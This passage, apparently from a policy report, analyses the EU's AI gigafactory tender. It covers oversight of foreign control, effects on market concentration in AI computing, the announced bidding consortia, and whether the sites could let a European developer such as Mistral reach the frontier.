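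Phase 2 funding could help keep a consortium to the plan, because the consortium gets the money only if it has met its contractual obligations. If those include a minimum share of European customers and a deadline for the new software, the consortium would have a strong reason to meet them, provided it believes the next EU budget will fund Phase 2.

Supporters can also point to the Public Governance Body. Under the regulation, the Council of the European Union requires its prior approval for three kinds of decision:

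- access agreements with foreign entities that might raise strategic or security concerns;
- substantial changes to the site's legal and financial structure or control, such as a new ultimate owner or the removal of critical assets from the EU;
- a significant change in the site's strategic purpose.

This gives the body real power over takeovers. A takeover like the one an American firm planned for Solvinity, a Dutch cloud company, would have to go to the body if it involved a gigafactory's ultimate owner. The body's power over customers is less certain, because the Council did not define which agreements "might raise concerns" and the consortium keeps its management and operational autonomy. An American cloud company could also sign through a European subsidiary and might then argue that no foreign entity was involved. EuroHPC JU says only that the body "may suggest" further measures if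 it finds a site's screening inadequate.

The governments on the body will have helped pay for the site and will want it to succeed, so they may be reluctant to turn away its largest customer, particularly in the first years, when it has few others.

### What would show who is in control

The first evidence will be the Coordinator's self-declaration of ownership. It must identify anyone with at least 5% of the shares or votes, explain how the company appoints its managers, and disclose commercial or financial links that could give someone control of it. If the bid does well, an EU validation service then asks for supporting documents, such as shareholder agreements and meeting minutes, and completes its check before anyone signs.

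The result of that check is normally valid for 36 months, while the main contract runs for six and a half years. The Coordinator must immediately report any change in its ownership or control, and a foreign takeover could end the contract. But EuroHPC JU does not schedule a second check halfway through. A second check would be useful because a lender or customer can gain influence without buying shares.

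Bidders must also disclose foreign governments' financial contributions of €4 million or more per country over the previous three years. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are on the list of eligible countries, so these disclosures could reveal state money behind a private investor.

The ownership papers would not settle the matter alone. A long contract can give a customer control over a company, but EuroHPC JU's guidance suggests that it would usually have to come with some structural link, such as a shareholding. An American customer with half the capacity and no shares would therefore probably pass the test, however much the site depended on it. The contracts would say more about such a case, in particular:

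- how much capacity each anchor customer has, for how long, and whether it has first claim on the expansion;
- who holds the administrator passwords and encryption keys in each part of the site;
- whether the operator can check an anchor customer's list of users and cut off those who fail the screening;
- what the consortium loses if it misses its dates for European software or a wider customer base;
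- how long the site could keep running if a foreign supplier stopped providing licences, updates and spare parts.

Outsiders may learn little about foreign control of the sites, because the ownership documents and the bids are confidential. The Council of the European Union requires every operator to send the Governing Board a yearly audit report and data on how the EU's share of computing time was used. That requirement does not cover the capacity that anchor customers rent, where foreign companies would have the most control.

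## What the plan would do to concentration in AI computing

A gigafactory could satisfy every rule on ownership and still leave most AI computing with the companies that have it today. Economists call a market concentrated when a few firms make most of the sales or own most of the capacity. At least four markets in AI computing fit that description, and the gigafactories would affect them differently:

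| Market | Who leads now | Likely effect of seven gigafactories |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Nvidia, well ahead of AMD and Google | More sales for the same companies |
| Cloud and data-centre capacity | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, with 70% of the European cloud market | Some stronger European suppliers, small on a world scale |
| Model development | Five American companies, which had trained 25 of the 36 largest models counted in 2025 | Little, unless one new developer rents much of a site |
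| Access for smaller users | Large clouds, specialised AI clouds and the public AI factories | A noticeable gain for researchers, small firms and public bodies |

Access to AI computing can improve without the market becoming less concentrated. A start-up that gets free computing time is better off even if the chips come from Nvidia and Amazon's share of the cloud market stays the same.

### Seven sites next to five companies

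At the tender's minimum sizes, the four medium-sized sites would open with a total of 100,000 H100-equivalents and the three large ones with 120,000, for a combined 220,000. At full scale, each category would have 300,000, for a combined 600,000. Consortia may build more, and EuroHPC JU awards points for capacity up to 100,000 at a medium-sized site and 200,000 at a large one. If every winner built to those limits, the seven sites would have 1 million.

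According to figures from Epoch AI and Stanford HAI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned AI chips equivalent to about 12.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, an average of 2.4 million per company. Their combined share was 71% of the world total.

| Seven gigafactories together | Phase 1 minimum | Full-scale minimum | Most that earns points |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 220,000 | 600,000 | 1,000,000 |
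| Compared with world capacity, end of 2025 | 1.3% | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| Compared with the five American companies | 1.8% | 4.9% | 8.2% |
| Compared with the average one of the five | 9% | 25% | 41% |

At full scale, all seven sites together would have about a quarter of what each of these companies owned, on average, a year ago. The two estimates may not count exactly the same chips, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

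The American companies are still adding capacity. If it doubles during 2026 (an illustrative rate), they will own about 24 million H100-equivalents at the end of this year, and 600,000 would be 2.5% of that. Two more years of doubling would bring their total to 97 million by the end of 2028, when the first gigafactories might open. The 220,000 of Phase 1 would then be about 0.2% of the American total. The full-scale gigafactories would have about 3% of the capacity that RAND, in a more cautious projection, expects the United States to have in 2030.

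Even on generous assumptions, the plan would hardly reduce world concentration. If all 600,000 had been added at the end of 2025, the five companies' share would have fallen from 71% to 68.6%, a smaller change than the eight percentage points they had gained since early 2024. If they had also rented half of the new capacity, they would have controlled 70.3%.

The effect on the European cloud market could be larger. Synergy Research Group valued that market at €61 billion in 2024, so European providers' 15% share was worth about €9 billion. Seven full-scale sites that sold 70% of their hours at €2.00 would earn about €7.4 billion a year. But the market is growing quickly, and if it grew by 20% a year, it would reach about €180 billion in 2030. The gigafactories' revenue would then be about 4% of the market, a useful addition, though the Commission wants European providers to gain 15 percentage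 points by 2035. The 4% is also an upper estimate, because some customers would have bought from another European provider anyway, and computing that Amazon rented from a gigafactory and resold would count towards Amazon's cloud sales.

### Who wants to build the sites

EuroHPC JU has not named any bidders, but several groups have announced plans. Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, reported in mid-November that Nokia, Nscale, Skeleton, Telia and Verda had formed AI Gigafactory Northern. Nokia would supply the network linking the group's four sites, in Oulu (Finland), Iru (Estonia), Valmiera (Latvia) and Sweden. Nscale of Britain and Verda of Finland are young AI cloud companies with their own software for training and running models. Telia is a Swedish telecoms operator, and Skeleton makes energy storage.

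Under the tender rules, at least one site in such a group must reach 75,000 H100-equivalents in Phase 2. If the others stay smaller, EuroHPC JU divides the EU's money among the sites in proportion to their chips. It may also give a cross-border bid a higher mark for impact if it would serve researchers and firms in more countries.

The Spanish group wants to build its gigafactory at Móra la Nova in Catalonia. Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) lists its members as the telecoms company Telefónica, the construction group ACS, the bank Santander, the AI company Multiverse Computing, the Catalan government and SETT, a state-owned technology investor. Telefónica, ACS and Santander would together hold 47% of the project company, according to Revista Ejecutivos' *Telefónica, ACS y Santander controlarán el 47 % de la gigafactoría* (2026).

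The Catalan government approved the sale of more than 132,000 square metres of land for the site only about two weeks before the bid deadline, according to Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026). The deadline was 3 December, so the group was evidently aiming for one of the three large sites.

Spain's public funding was less settled. In October, Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) reported that Spain and Portugal had committed €200 million for Phase 1 but had not agreed on the project. The €200 million is exactly the national contribution one large site needs to receive the maximum EU funding in that phase. Spain had secured another €50 million for Phase 2, when the national contribution needed could be as much as €800 million.

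Scaleway, the cloud company of the telecoms group Iliad, leads AION, a consortium in France. Its partners include the chip designer SiPearl, the supercomputer maker Bull, the research institute Inria, and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. AION eventually aims for 288,000 H100-equivalents, almost three times the minimum for a large site.

Germany has several contenders. Rhein-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026) named Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the group that owns the Lidl supermarkets. Polarise (2026), an AI cloud company, said in August that it intended to bid as part of a consortium. The state of Bavaria backs a separate project, Blue Swan, near Schweinfurt. If the German government's money covers only one site, choosing one of these bids could rule out the others.

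Italy and Poland have signed the joint purchasing agreement, so consortia there can also draw on national money. Romania has a project called the Black Sea AI Gigafactory. None of the consortium members named here is an American cloud company, although any of the sites could have one as a customer.

### Whether the rules favour established companies

The telecoms companies Telefónica, Iliad, Deutsche Telekom and Telia stand out among the bidders. The €200 million turnover requirement applies to the whole bidding group, and a start-up can rely on larger partners, so the requirement is probably not the main reason telecoms companies are prominent. A group can even use an outside company's accounts to meet it, but EuroHPC JU may then require that company to sign the contract or guarantee its performance.

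The cost of a site is a much higher barrier. At €30,000 per H100-equivalent, the price in the earlier cost example, the first 40,000 would cost €1.2 billion, six times the required turnover. An applicant would need all of it before the first public payment. A large company can borrow against its other businesses until then, but a start-up needs investors who will accept the whole risk.

The scoring also helps established companies, but only a little. Financial commitments, experience, electricity supply and the quality of the location together account for 10.6 of the 100 points in the final score. A bid needs 6.4 of those to avoid rejection, so the best-connected consortium can gain only 4.2 points over one that barely passes. Reaching the minimum is the hard part for a newcomer, which needs land, a grid connection and financial backing before it can compete on price or service. Energy companies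 would also have an advantage here, but they are less prominent than telecoms companies among the groups announced so far.

Help for a telecoms company can still be good for competition. Deutsche Telekom is an incumbent in telephone and internet services, but it has only 2% of the European cloud market. A gigafactory could make it a stronger rival to Amazon and Microsoft. Young European AI clouds that lose the tender may have the most to fear. They would compete with a site that has a guaranteed public customer for five years, and some of their own clients could get free computing hours there.

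### About a tenth of each site for public users

The public buyers' share of a site depends on the price of computing and the cost of the equipment. EU and national money together can reach 34% of that cost over five years. If the equipment costs K euros per H100-equivalent and an hour of its time costs p euros, the largest share of the hours that this money can buy is

maximum public share = (0.34 × K) ÷ (5 × 8,760 × p)

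With K at €30,000, the maximum is 15.5% at €1.50 an hour, 11.6% at €2.00 and 7.8% at €3.00. A larger site does not change the maximum, because the funding limit and the number of hours grow in proportion. Cheaper chips may not change it much either, since hourly prices tend to fall with equipment costs. In Phase 1, the EU's fixed limit of €100 million lowers the maximum for a medium site of the minimum size to about 9% at €2.00 an hour. Extra national purchases could raise these shares.

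Across all seven sites, public buyers would spend up to €400 million a year in Phase 1. At €2.00 an hour each, that would pay for about 23,000 H100-equivalents running all year, slightly less than JUPITER's estimated capacity. The remaining 197,000 would be for other paying customers.

EuroHPC JU's initial mix of services indicates who would get the public computing time. If every service had the same price, about 13,000 of the 23,000 would go to managed hardware and development tools, mainly for researchers and AI developers. The remaining 10,000 would run finished services for public administrations and small firms. These groups are the intended users, but they have no quotas.

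Any government in the joint purchase can buy computing time from a winning site in another country, on the terms that EuroHPC JU has negotiated. A small state could therefore get computing for its universities without having a gigafactory of its own.

### Wider access, but the same suppliers

Supporters of subsidised computing have a good case on access. The 13,000 H100-equivalents for researchers and developers could support around 450 projects at a time if each received the average award on EuroHPC JU's supercomputers, roughly 28 chips for a year. EuroHPC JU had approved roughly 570 projects a year since December 2021, so the public purchase could increase that number by about 80%. Many of the older chips in those supercomputers are slower than an H100, so each new project could also do more. Public administrations and small firms would gain AI they can use without hiring specialists, which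 they rarely got from the supercomputers.

Critics can reply that the plan strengthens the companies at the top of the market. At €30,000 per H100-equivalent, the seven consortia would have to spend €6.6 billion on equipment for Phase 1 and €18 billion in total to reach the full-scale minimum. Chips are usually the largest part of that cost, and all 11 chips on EuroHPC JU's reference list are American. Public buyers' payments for computing time help the consortia pay for their Nvidia orders.

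Nvidia's competitors have a fair chance under the pricing rules. Because EuroHPC JU adjusts prices for performance, a bidder offering AMD's MI455X would match a bid with Nvidia's Vera Rubin on price by charging about 6% less per chip-hour. EuroHPC JU also considers whether a bidder depends on one vendor, has accepted exclusive supply terms, or must buy products in bundles, but these factors are only part of a criterion worth 1.6 points in the final score. A consortium that thinks its customers want Nvidia chips has little reason to choose anything else.

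Large cloud companies could benefit as tenants of the gigafactories. Open Future, citing the Commission's impact assessment for the Cloud and AI Development Act, notes that data-centre owners often prefer to lease new space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts bring a faster return. A gigafactory operator, with more than a billion euros to recover, would have the same incentive.

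About a tenth of a site's capacity could go to hundreds of small users while one American company rented half of it. The public computing hours would add substantially to what European researchers have now, so critics are wrong to dismiss them as trivial. But supporters go too far if they present the gigafactories as a way to break up the market for AI computing, because the public buyers have little influence over who uses most of the capacity.

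The public hours would probably change concentration in model development very little. Several hundred separate projects may produce good research and many specialised models, but together they would not create a competitor to the largest American developers. A private contract could have a larger effect. If a consortium rented half of a large site to one European developer, that company would get 20,000 H100-equivalents in Phase 1, almost as many as the public users of all seven sites combined.

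### Competition policy as an alternative

The EU could also act on market power directly, without helping anyone build computing capacity. In cloud computing, a large part of the problem is the difficulty of switching providers. A company that has stored its data with one provider and written its software around that provider's tools may stay even when a competitor is cheaper. The EU's Data Act addresses part of this by banning switching charges from 12 January 2027. Common technical standards would help with the rest by letting customers move their software without rewriting it.

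Developers have written much of the world's AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which makes other companies' chips harder to adopt. Under EU competition law, the Commission can fine a dominant company that abuses its position, for example by forcing customers to buy one product to get another. One successful case could affect every buyer in Europe, rather than only the customers of a gigafactory.

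Governments could instead spend the same €400 million a year renting 23,000 H100-equivalents from existing European cloud companies, if those companies had the capacity and charged €2.00 an hour for each. Researchers might get computing time well before 2028, and the money could go to many suppliers rather than seven. But small suppliers might be unable to provide thousands of connected chips for one job, and short contracts would do little to persuade a bank to finance a new data centre.

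The Commission's main proposal in this area is the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on. The Commission intends to triple the EU's data-centre capacity, which would make computing easier to find but could leave the market just as concentrated. For example, if Amazon, Microsoft and Google take 65 of every 100 units of capacity, in line with the Commission's forecast of their demand, tripling capacity without changing the shares would give them 195 units and raise everyone else's total from 35 to 105.

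To reduce concentration, the EU would also have to influence who gets the new space or whose services customers buy. European public bodies could use their ordinary cloud spending to support European providers, much as American intelligence agencies supported Amazon. To reach the Commission's target for 2035, European providers would need four times their present revenue even if the market only doubled by then.

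Competition policy also has limits. Large cases often take years, and the right to leave Amazon does little for a customer who needs 5,000 connected chips and can't find them elsewhere. The two approaches therefore work better together. EuroHPC JU has made a modest start by giving bidders marks in the tender for supporting containers, which package a program so it can run on different systems. It could go further by requiring easy switching in every public contract, so that subsidised users would not become tied to the site that gave them free hours.

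### The figures to collect

The most useful measure of access would be the number of public users who could not have obtained similar computing elsewhere. A count of all users would exaggerate the benefit, because it would include a start-up that stopped paying a European cloud company once it could get free hours at a gigafactory. EuroHPC JU could ask applicants what they used before, what they paid, and what they would do if it turned them down. The subsidy is widening access if most would have delayed or abandoned their projects, but it is mainly drawing customers away from European competitors if most would have rented from them.

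For cloud capacity, each operator would need to report how many chip-hours go to each large customer, including hours that the customer resells. These figures could then be compared with each customer's existing market share, because a new site reduces a company's share only if the company takes a smaller share of the site than it already has of the market. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google do account for 65% of European demand in 2028, a gigafactory that rents them half of its capacity would reduce their share slightly, while one that rents them 80% would increase it.

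Revenue figures also need care. A European operator that rents chips to Microsoft earns European revenue, but Microsoft keeps the customers and can move them elsewhere when the contract ends. European providers' market share should therefore count only sales to the companies and public bodies that use the computing. For chips, the equivalent figure is the share of each consortium's chip spending that goes to its largest supplier, in Phase 1 and after the expansion. A fall in that share would be the first sign that operators were using their purchasing power to bring in a second supplier.

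## Whether the sites could produce a new frontier developer

A wider choice of chips would not change whose models Europeans use. In June 2026 the United States limited foreign access to two of the American developer Anthropic's advanced models, according to Landauro and Howcroft in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*. European data centres do not protect against such a decision, because an operator can run only the models it has a right to use. A European frontier developer would offer better protection, and the gigafactories' original purpose was to train the largest models.

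### How large a training run a site could support

The amount of arithmetic in a training run is

training operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can do per second, and utilisation is the share of that speed it reaches in practice. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. A chip can be busy almost all the time and still fall well short of its peak, because it often waits for data, so 40% is a reasonable assumption. For 100,000 H100-equivalents over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the result is

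100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations.

With 8-bit numbers, an H100 works twice as fast. Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that developers will train even their largest models this way. The table gives both results for a 90-day run:

| Computing used | H100-equivalents | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
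| Large site, full scale | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 6.2 × 10^26 |
| Large site, Phase 1 | 40,000 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| Medium site, Phase 1 | 25,000 | 7.8 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Public share of a large site, full scale | 11,600 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| Public share of a large site, Phase 1 | 4,600 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^25 |

The last two rows assume that public buyers pay €2.00 an hour and spread their hours evenly over the year. All but the smallest of these runs would use several times the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations.

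The type of chip matters too, because the tender's index mixes several number formats. By Nesov's figures, the 13,800 Vera Rubin chips that would satisfy the full-scale minimum could do about 7.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days with 8-bit numbers, but only 1.7 × 10^26 with 16-bit numbers. Nvidia has put most of its recent improvements into the less precise formats.

### Compared with the frontier

The largest training run Epoch AI has estimated is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from the same year, at 1.5 × 10^26 but labels that estimate speculative. Leading developers now publish few such details, so the best guide for 2026 and later is how much computing capacity they have. Nesov starts from the electrical power of their data centres and applies the same formula, assuming 8-bit numbers, 40% utilisation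 and three months of training.

| Training run | Operations | Large sites needed, Phase 1 | Large sites needed, full scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10^26 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Largest models of 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 5 | 2 |
| Largest models of 2027 | 6 × 10^27 | 24 | 10 |
| Largest models of 2028 | 2 × 10^28 | 80 | 32 |

A large gigafactory at full scale could therefore have trained any 2025 model whose training compute has been publicly estimated. But the first sites will probably open in late 2028 at their Phase 1 size. In 90 days, a site with 40,000 H100-equivalents could perform about half the computation used to train Grok 4, or an eightieth of what Nesov expects for the largest models of 2028. Running for six months would only double the total. Even if developers could pool all seven sites at full scale, they would reach about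 3.7 × 10^27 operations, less than Nesov's estimate for 2027.

Nesov's later figures depend on guesses about how many gigawatts each company will have and how much of that it will devote to one training run, so they could easily be off by a factor of several. Even if the 2028 estimate were five times too high, matching the reduced figure would still take 16 large sites in Phase 1. Epoch AI's long-run trend suggests the estimate is too low instead. Training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate the frontier would rise from Grok 4's level to about 6 × 10^28 operations in 2028.

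Models trained with more than 10^26 operations will also be more common by then. Epoch AI dates the first to February 2025. By extending current trends, it expects about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A gigafactory could help a European developer train such a model, but doing so would no longer put the developer at the frontier.

### The research behind the final run

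Comparing only final training runs overstates what the gigafactories could do, because frontier developers use most of their research computing for other work. Before a large run, researchers train many smaller models to learn which data, designs and settings work. Some of these experiments fail, and others lead to changes that require more experiments. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has described this work as essential before a company commits to an expensive run, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

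The computation used in a model's final training run can be a misleading guide to the total needed to develop it. OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI probably used more in total to develop GPT-5, including experiments. The company's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

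Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Reported figures suggest it divided its computing that year roughly equally between research and serving customers, so about 870,000 were for research, almost nine times the computing of a full-scale large gigafactory. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers in the study, had about 615,000 for all purposes. OpenAI last had as little computing as one full-scale large site at the end of 2023, when it used about 103,000 H100-equivalents.

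These numbers do not convert exactly into the tender's units, because Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed alone. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts Nvidia's GB200 as 2.53 H100s, whereas EuroHPC JU counts it as 3.44, but this difference is small compared with the gap.

A 90-day run on 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost about €430 million at €2.00 an hour, which several European companies could afford once. Renting the same chips all year for experiments would cost €1.75 billion, and a developer would have to pay that every year. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025, by Epoch AI's account of its finances. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure of all kinds, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

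### How a smaller developer could keep up

A newcomer does not have to repeat everything the leaders did, because better algorithms reach the same quality with fewer operations and many of the methods are public. One of the most important is the mixture of experts, in which each piece of text passes through only a few parts of the model. A model with 8 trillion parameters, for example, might use only 1 trillion for any one word. Nesov, drawing on a paper from January 2025, estimates that using an eighth of the parameters at a time has about the same benefit as tripling the training computation, and that using a thirtieth has about the same benefit as multiplying it by six.

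European researchers have made some efficiency gains. The European Commission's *Commission supports breakthrough European AI architecture developed on EuroHPC supercomputers* describes Dragon, a model design that reaches leading quality with a third of the computing. But the first Dragon model has only 3.6 billion parameters, and designs that save computing in small models do not always save as much in large ones.

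Training computation at the frontier grows fivefold a year, so a developer with an eightieth of the leaders' computation is about 2.7 years behind them in computing terms. A threefold gain in efficiency would make up about eight months of that, as long as the leaders did not have the same gain. To close the whole gap, a European developer would need four such gains that its rivals lacked. That seems unlikely, because the leaders can read the same papers and have far more chips to find their own improvements.

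China offers better evidence that a smaller developer can stay close to the leaders. The best Chinese models are some months behind the leading American ones, although Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips. In a comment on the same post, Nesov suggests that Chinese developers compensate by building models that activate very few parameters at a time, which reduces the computing needed for both training and use. China's six leading AI firms also earn only about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together make from AI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

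But Chinese developers have fewer chips only in comparison with the largest companies in the world. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre. The largest before Colossus 2 had about 700,000 H100-equivalents, so Horinger probably has at least 50,000. That one site would be larger than a large gigafactory in Phase 1, and China has several competing developers with customers and experienced staff. Their success suggests that Europe could get by with much less computing than the United States, but not with only a rented share of one gigafactory.

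A shortage of training data may also slow the leaders. Nesov assumes that about 200 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of distinct material are available, and calculates that a run of 2 × 10^28 operations would ideally use 900 trillion. Developers would have to repeat data or build larger models, and each extra operation would probably achieve less. A run of 6 × 10^26 operations would need only about 110 trillion tokens. A follower's smaller computing budget could therefore be less of a disadvantage than the ratio between the budgets suggests. But the follower would still have to collect and clean more than half of the available material under Europe's tighter legal limits.

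xAI had plenty of chips, yet Grok 4 was not clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which used less data. Transformer reports a suspicion that xAI lacked some of its rivals' algorithmic improvements. If so, even the largest known training run could not make up for less research experience, which Europe is short of too.

### What the undivided allocation is worth

The best chance of a large training run on public hours comes from the clause that asks operators to provide one undivided block of chips for exceptionally heavy jobs. EuroHPC JU gives training large foundation models as its example of such a job and wants these jobs to take priority over other work.

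The clause could make the public share more powerful than the earlier table implies. At a large site in Phase 1, public buyers could get 40 million chip-hours a year at €2.00 each. About 24 million of these would be for hardware and development services, the kind a training team needs. If public buyers gave all 24 million to one project over 90 days, it would have about 11,100 H100-equivalents. With 16-bit numbers, the project could do 3.5 × 10^25 operations, close to the 4 × 10^25 used to train Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model of 2024. With 8-bit numbers, it could do twice as many.

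That would be a serious research project, but the public buyers would have to give one team a full year of those hours. The same hours would support about a hundred projects of the average size EuroHPC awards. Governments that joined the plan to help their universities and small firms would have good reason to object.

The operator might object as well. It must provide the block only "to the extent possible", and it agrees the details with the public buyers. Freeing 11,100 chips would take more than a quarter of the site away from other users for three months. An operator that had promised those chips to paying customers could reasonably refuse, unless the public buyers had reserved the dates well in advance.

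The location of the chips also matters. If a bid covers several sites in one country, the EU buys its computing hours only from the largest, which keeps them in one place. A cross-border bid lacks this advantage, so the Nordic-Baltic group that Stan described would have trouble offering one large block of public computing time, even if its sites together had enough chips.

The clause covers only public buyers. A company that wanted to train a frontier model could instead lease part of a site and set the size of the block, the dates and the penalties in its own contract. Such a lease could more plausibly produce a new frontier developer than the public hours could, but none of the tender's award criteria specifically rewards a bidder for finding a tenant of this kind.

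### Mistral

Mistral is the obvious candidate. *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* (Mealha, 2026) mentions other European AI companies, but they are smaller or have different aims. Germany's Aleph Alpha concentrates on governments and regulated industries, and Helsing on defence.

By European standards, Mistral has a great deal of money. Orrick (2026), a law firm that has advised the company since its founding, lists its share sales:

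| Date | Amount raised |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | €105 million |
| December 2023 | €385 million |
| June 2024 | €600 million |
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion |
| September 2026 | €3 billion |

The total is about €5.8 billion, enough to pay two months of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bills in the third quarter of 2026. The latest sale valued Mistral at about €21 billion, and Anthropic's valuation is nearly 40 times as high. Mistral expects to reach $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026. You and Bye (2026) calculated in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI was already earning at a rate of more than $40 billion a year in August.

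A frontier developer needs revenue to pay for its next model. An investor may fund one expensive training run in the hope of future sales, but the developer needs a larger run every year or so. With $1 billion in revenue, Mistral could not rent a full-scale large gigafactory for a year at €2.00 per chip per hour, even if it had no other costs.

Chip supply is less of a problem for Mistral than one might expect. In March 2026 the company secured an $830 million loan to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips (Laurent 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU*). The chips are GB300s for a 44-megawatt data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris (TechRounder, *How Europe is building its own AI stack*). They equal about 62,800 H100s by the tender's index, about one and a half times what a large gigafactory must have in Phase 1. By Epoch AI's 8-bit measure they equal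 about 35,000, enough to perform 2.1 × 10^26 operations in a 90-day run.

Mistral planned to open this site in the second quarter of 2026, and by September it had a data centre running outside Paris and another under construction in Sweden. Europe's leading developer is therefore getting computing on the scale of a gigafactory's first phase about two years before the first gigafactory is likely to open. It has not yet caught up with American and Chinese developers, and The Stack's *Mistral to boost model research after Samsung-led €21bn valuation* describes it as struggling to keep pace with them. Mistral has had the new chips for only a few months, so the models it trains on them in 2027 will be a fairer test.

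*Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral is also targeting up to one gigawatt in Europe by 2030, although almost none of it exists. Under EuroHPC JU's guideline, all seven gigafactories at full scale would total 930 megawatts. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has spoken of the company's own computing growing "around 100% in the next five years". That would only double it, so he may have meant 100% a year, which would take it from 44 megawatts to about 1.4 gigawatts.

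Mistral is financing the expansion by selling computing in advance, much as EuroHPC JU buys it. Five organisations have committed for around five years, with no early exit: the chip-equipment maker ASML, the travel-technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and the financial institution Caisse des Dépôts. Landauro and Howcroft report that Microsoft has also agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's European infrastructure. These contracts are evidence that a European developer can find anchor customers without a gigafactory. They are weaker evidence of ordinary demand, because ASML is a major shareholder in Mistral, Caisse des Dépôts belongs to the French state, and Microsoft is an investor in Mistral and an American hyperscaler.

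Mistral does not seem to need a gigafactory, and it has not publicly joined a bid. EDF, the French electricity company, does not list Mistral as a member of the French consortium AION, and The Next Web's *French companies bid $10bn* mentions only "Mistral-adjacent partners". Mensch has said that Mistral plans to rely entirely on capacity it builds in the long term. It could still rent from a gigafactory to fill a gap, but it will also compete with the gigafactories for customers, engineers, chips and electricity.

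AION's proposed site shows what a gigafactory could offer if Mistral changed its mind. With 288,000 H100-equivalents, it could do about 1.8 × 10^27 operations in 90 days using 8-bit numbers, somewhat more than Nesov's estimate for the largest models of 2026. A developer with the whole site to itself in 2029 would be about three years behind the frontier, but much closer to it than any site of the minimum size would allow.

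### Public money for models

The EU also supports model development directly, on a much smaller scale. In February 2026 it launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition for a European company to build a model with at least 400 billion parameters. Applicants had to be under EU control and to have already developed models with more than 100 billion parameters, according to *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"*, an announcement by the Italian supercomputing centre Cineca. On 19 June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The consortium will publish its model openly and make it work in all 24 official EU languages.

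EUROPA receives up to 2.5% of EuroHPC JU's total computing capacity rather than a large cash grant. The AI Track's *EU Selects EUROPA Consortium to Build Open Frontier AI Model* reports that the allocation lasts one year. If, for illustration, EuroHPC JU's supercomputers together had 50,000 H100-equivalents, about twice JUPITER's capacity, EUROPA would get up to 1,250. Over a year, these could do about 1.6 × 10^25 operations with 16-bit numbers, or 3.2 × 10^25 with 8-bit numbers. The larger figure is about a fortieth of Nesov's estimate for the largest models of 2026.

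That is enough to train a good model of the required size, especially one that uses only some of its parameters at a time. But the Commission exaggerates when it associates 400 billion parameters with the world's most advanced systems. Meta had passed that size by 2024, and Nesov thinks the largest models of 2026 have about 10 trillion. When EuroHPC JU (2026) launched the competition, it set the harder goal of a model "designed to outperform state-of-the-art systems on a range of relevant tasks". EUROPA might achieve that in translation or in less widely spoken European languages, where larger developers have less reason to specialise. It is very unlikely to do so in mathematics, programming or scientific research.

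The EU's investment in Mistral may matter more. The Scaleup Europe Fund, which the EU backs and the investment firm EQT manages, was one of three lead investors in the company's €3 billion share sale. Mistral can use this money, unlike computing hours, to pay researchers, license data and find customers. It can also decide how much to spend on chips and where to run them.

### What would count as success

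The first sign would be a European-controlled developer leasing at least half of a large site, on one connected network, for several years. It could then run experiments continuously and occasionally use most of the leased capacity for a final training run. A single 90-day allocation would be much weaker evidence, because the developer would have nowhere to prepare its next model. The lease would also have to allow for newer chips, since those that were adequate in 2029 would quickly fall behind.

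A company using the sites could be considered a frontier developer if it released a general-purpose model that independent tests placed within about six months of the best available, and then a second that was just as close. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, would be a suitable measure. Six months is a judgement, but Chinese developers have shown that a follower can still compete at roughly that distance. The second model would suggest that the developer could keep up, since the first might owe its success to a temporary lead in some technique.

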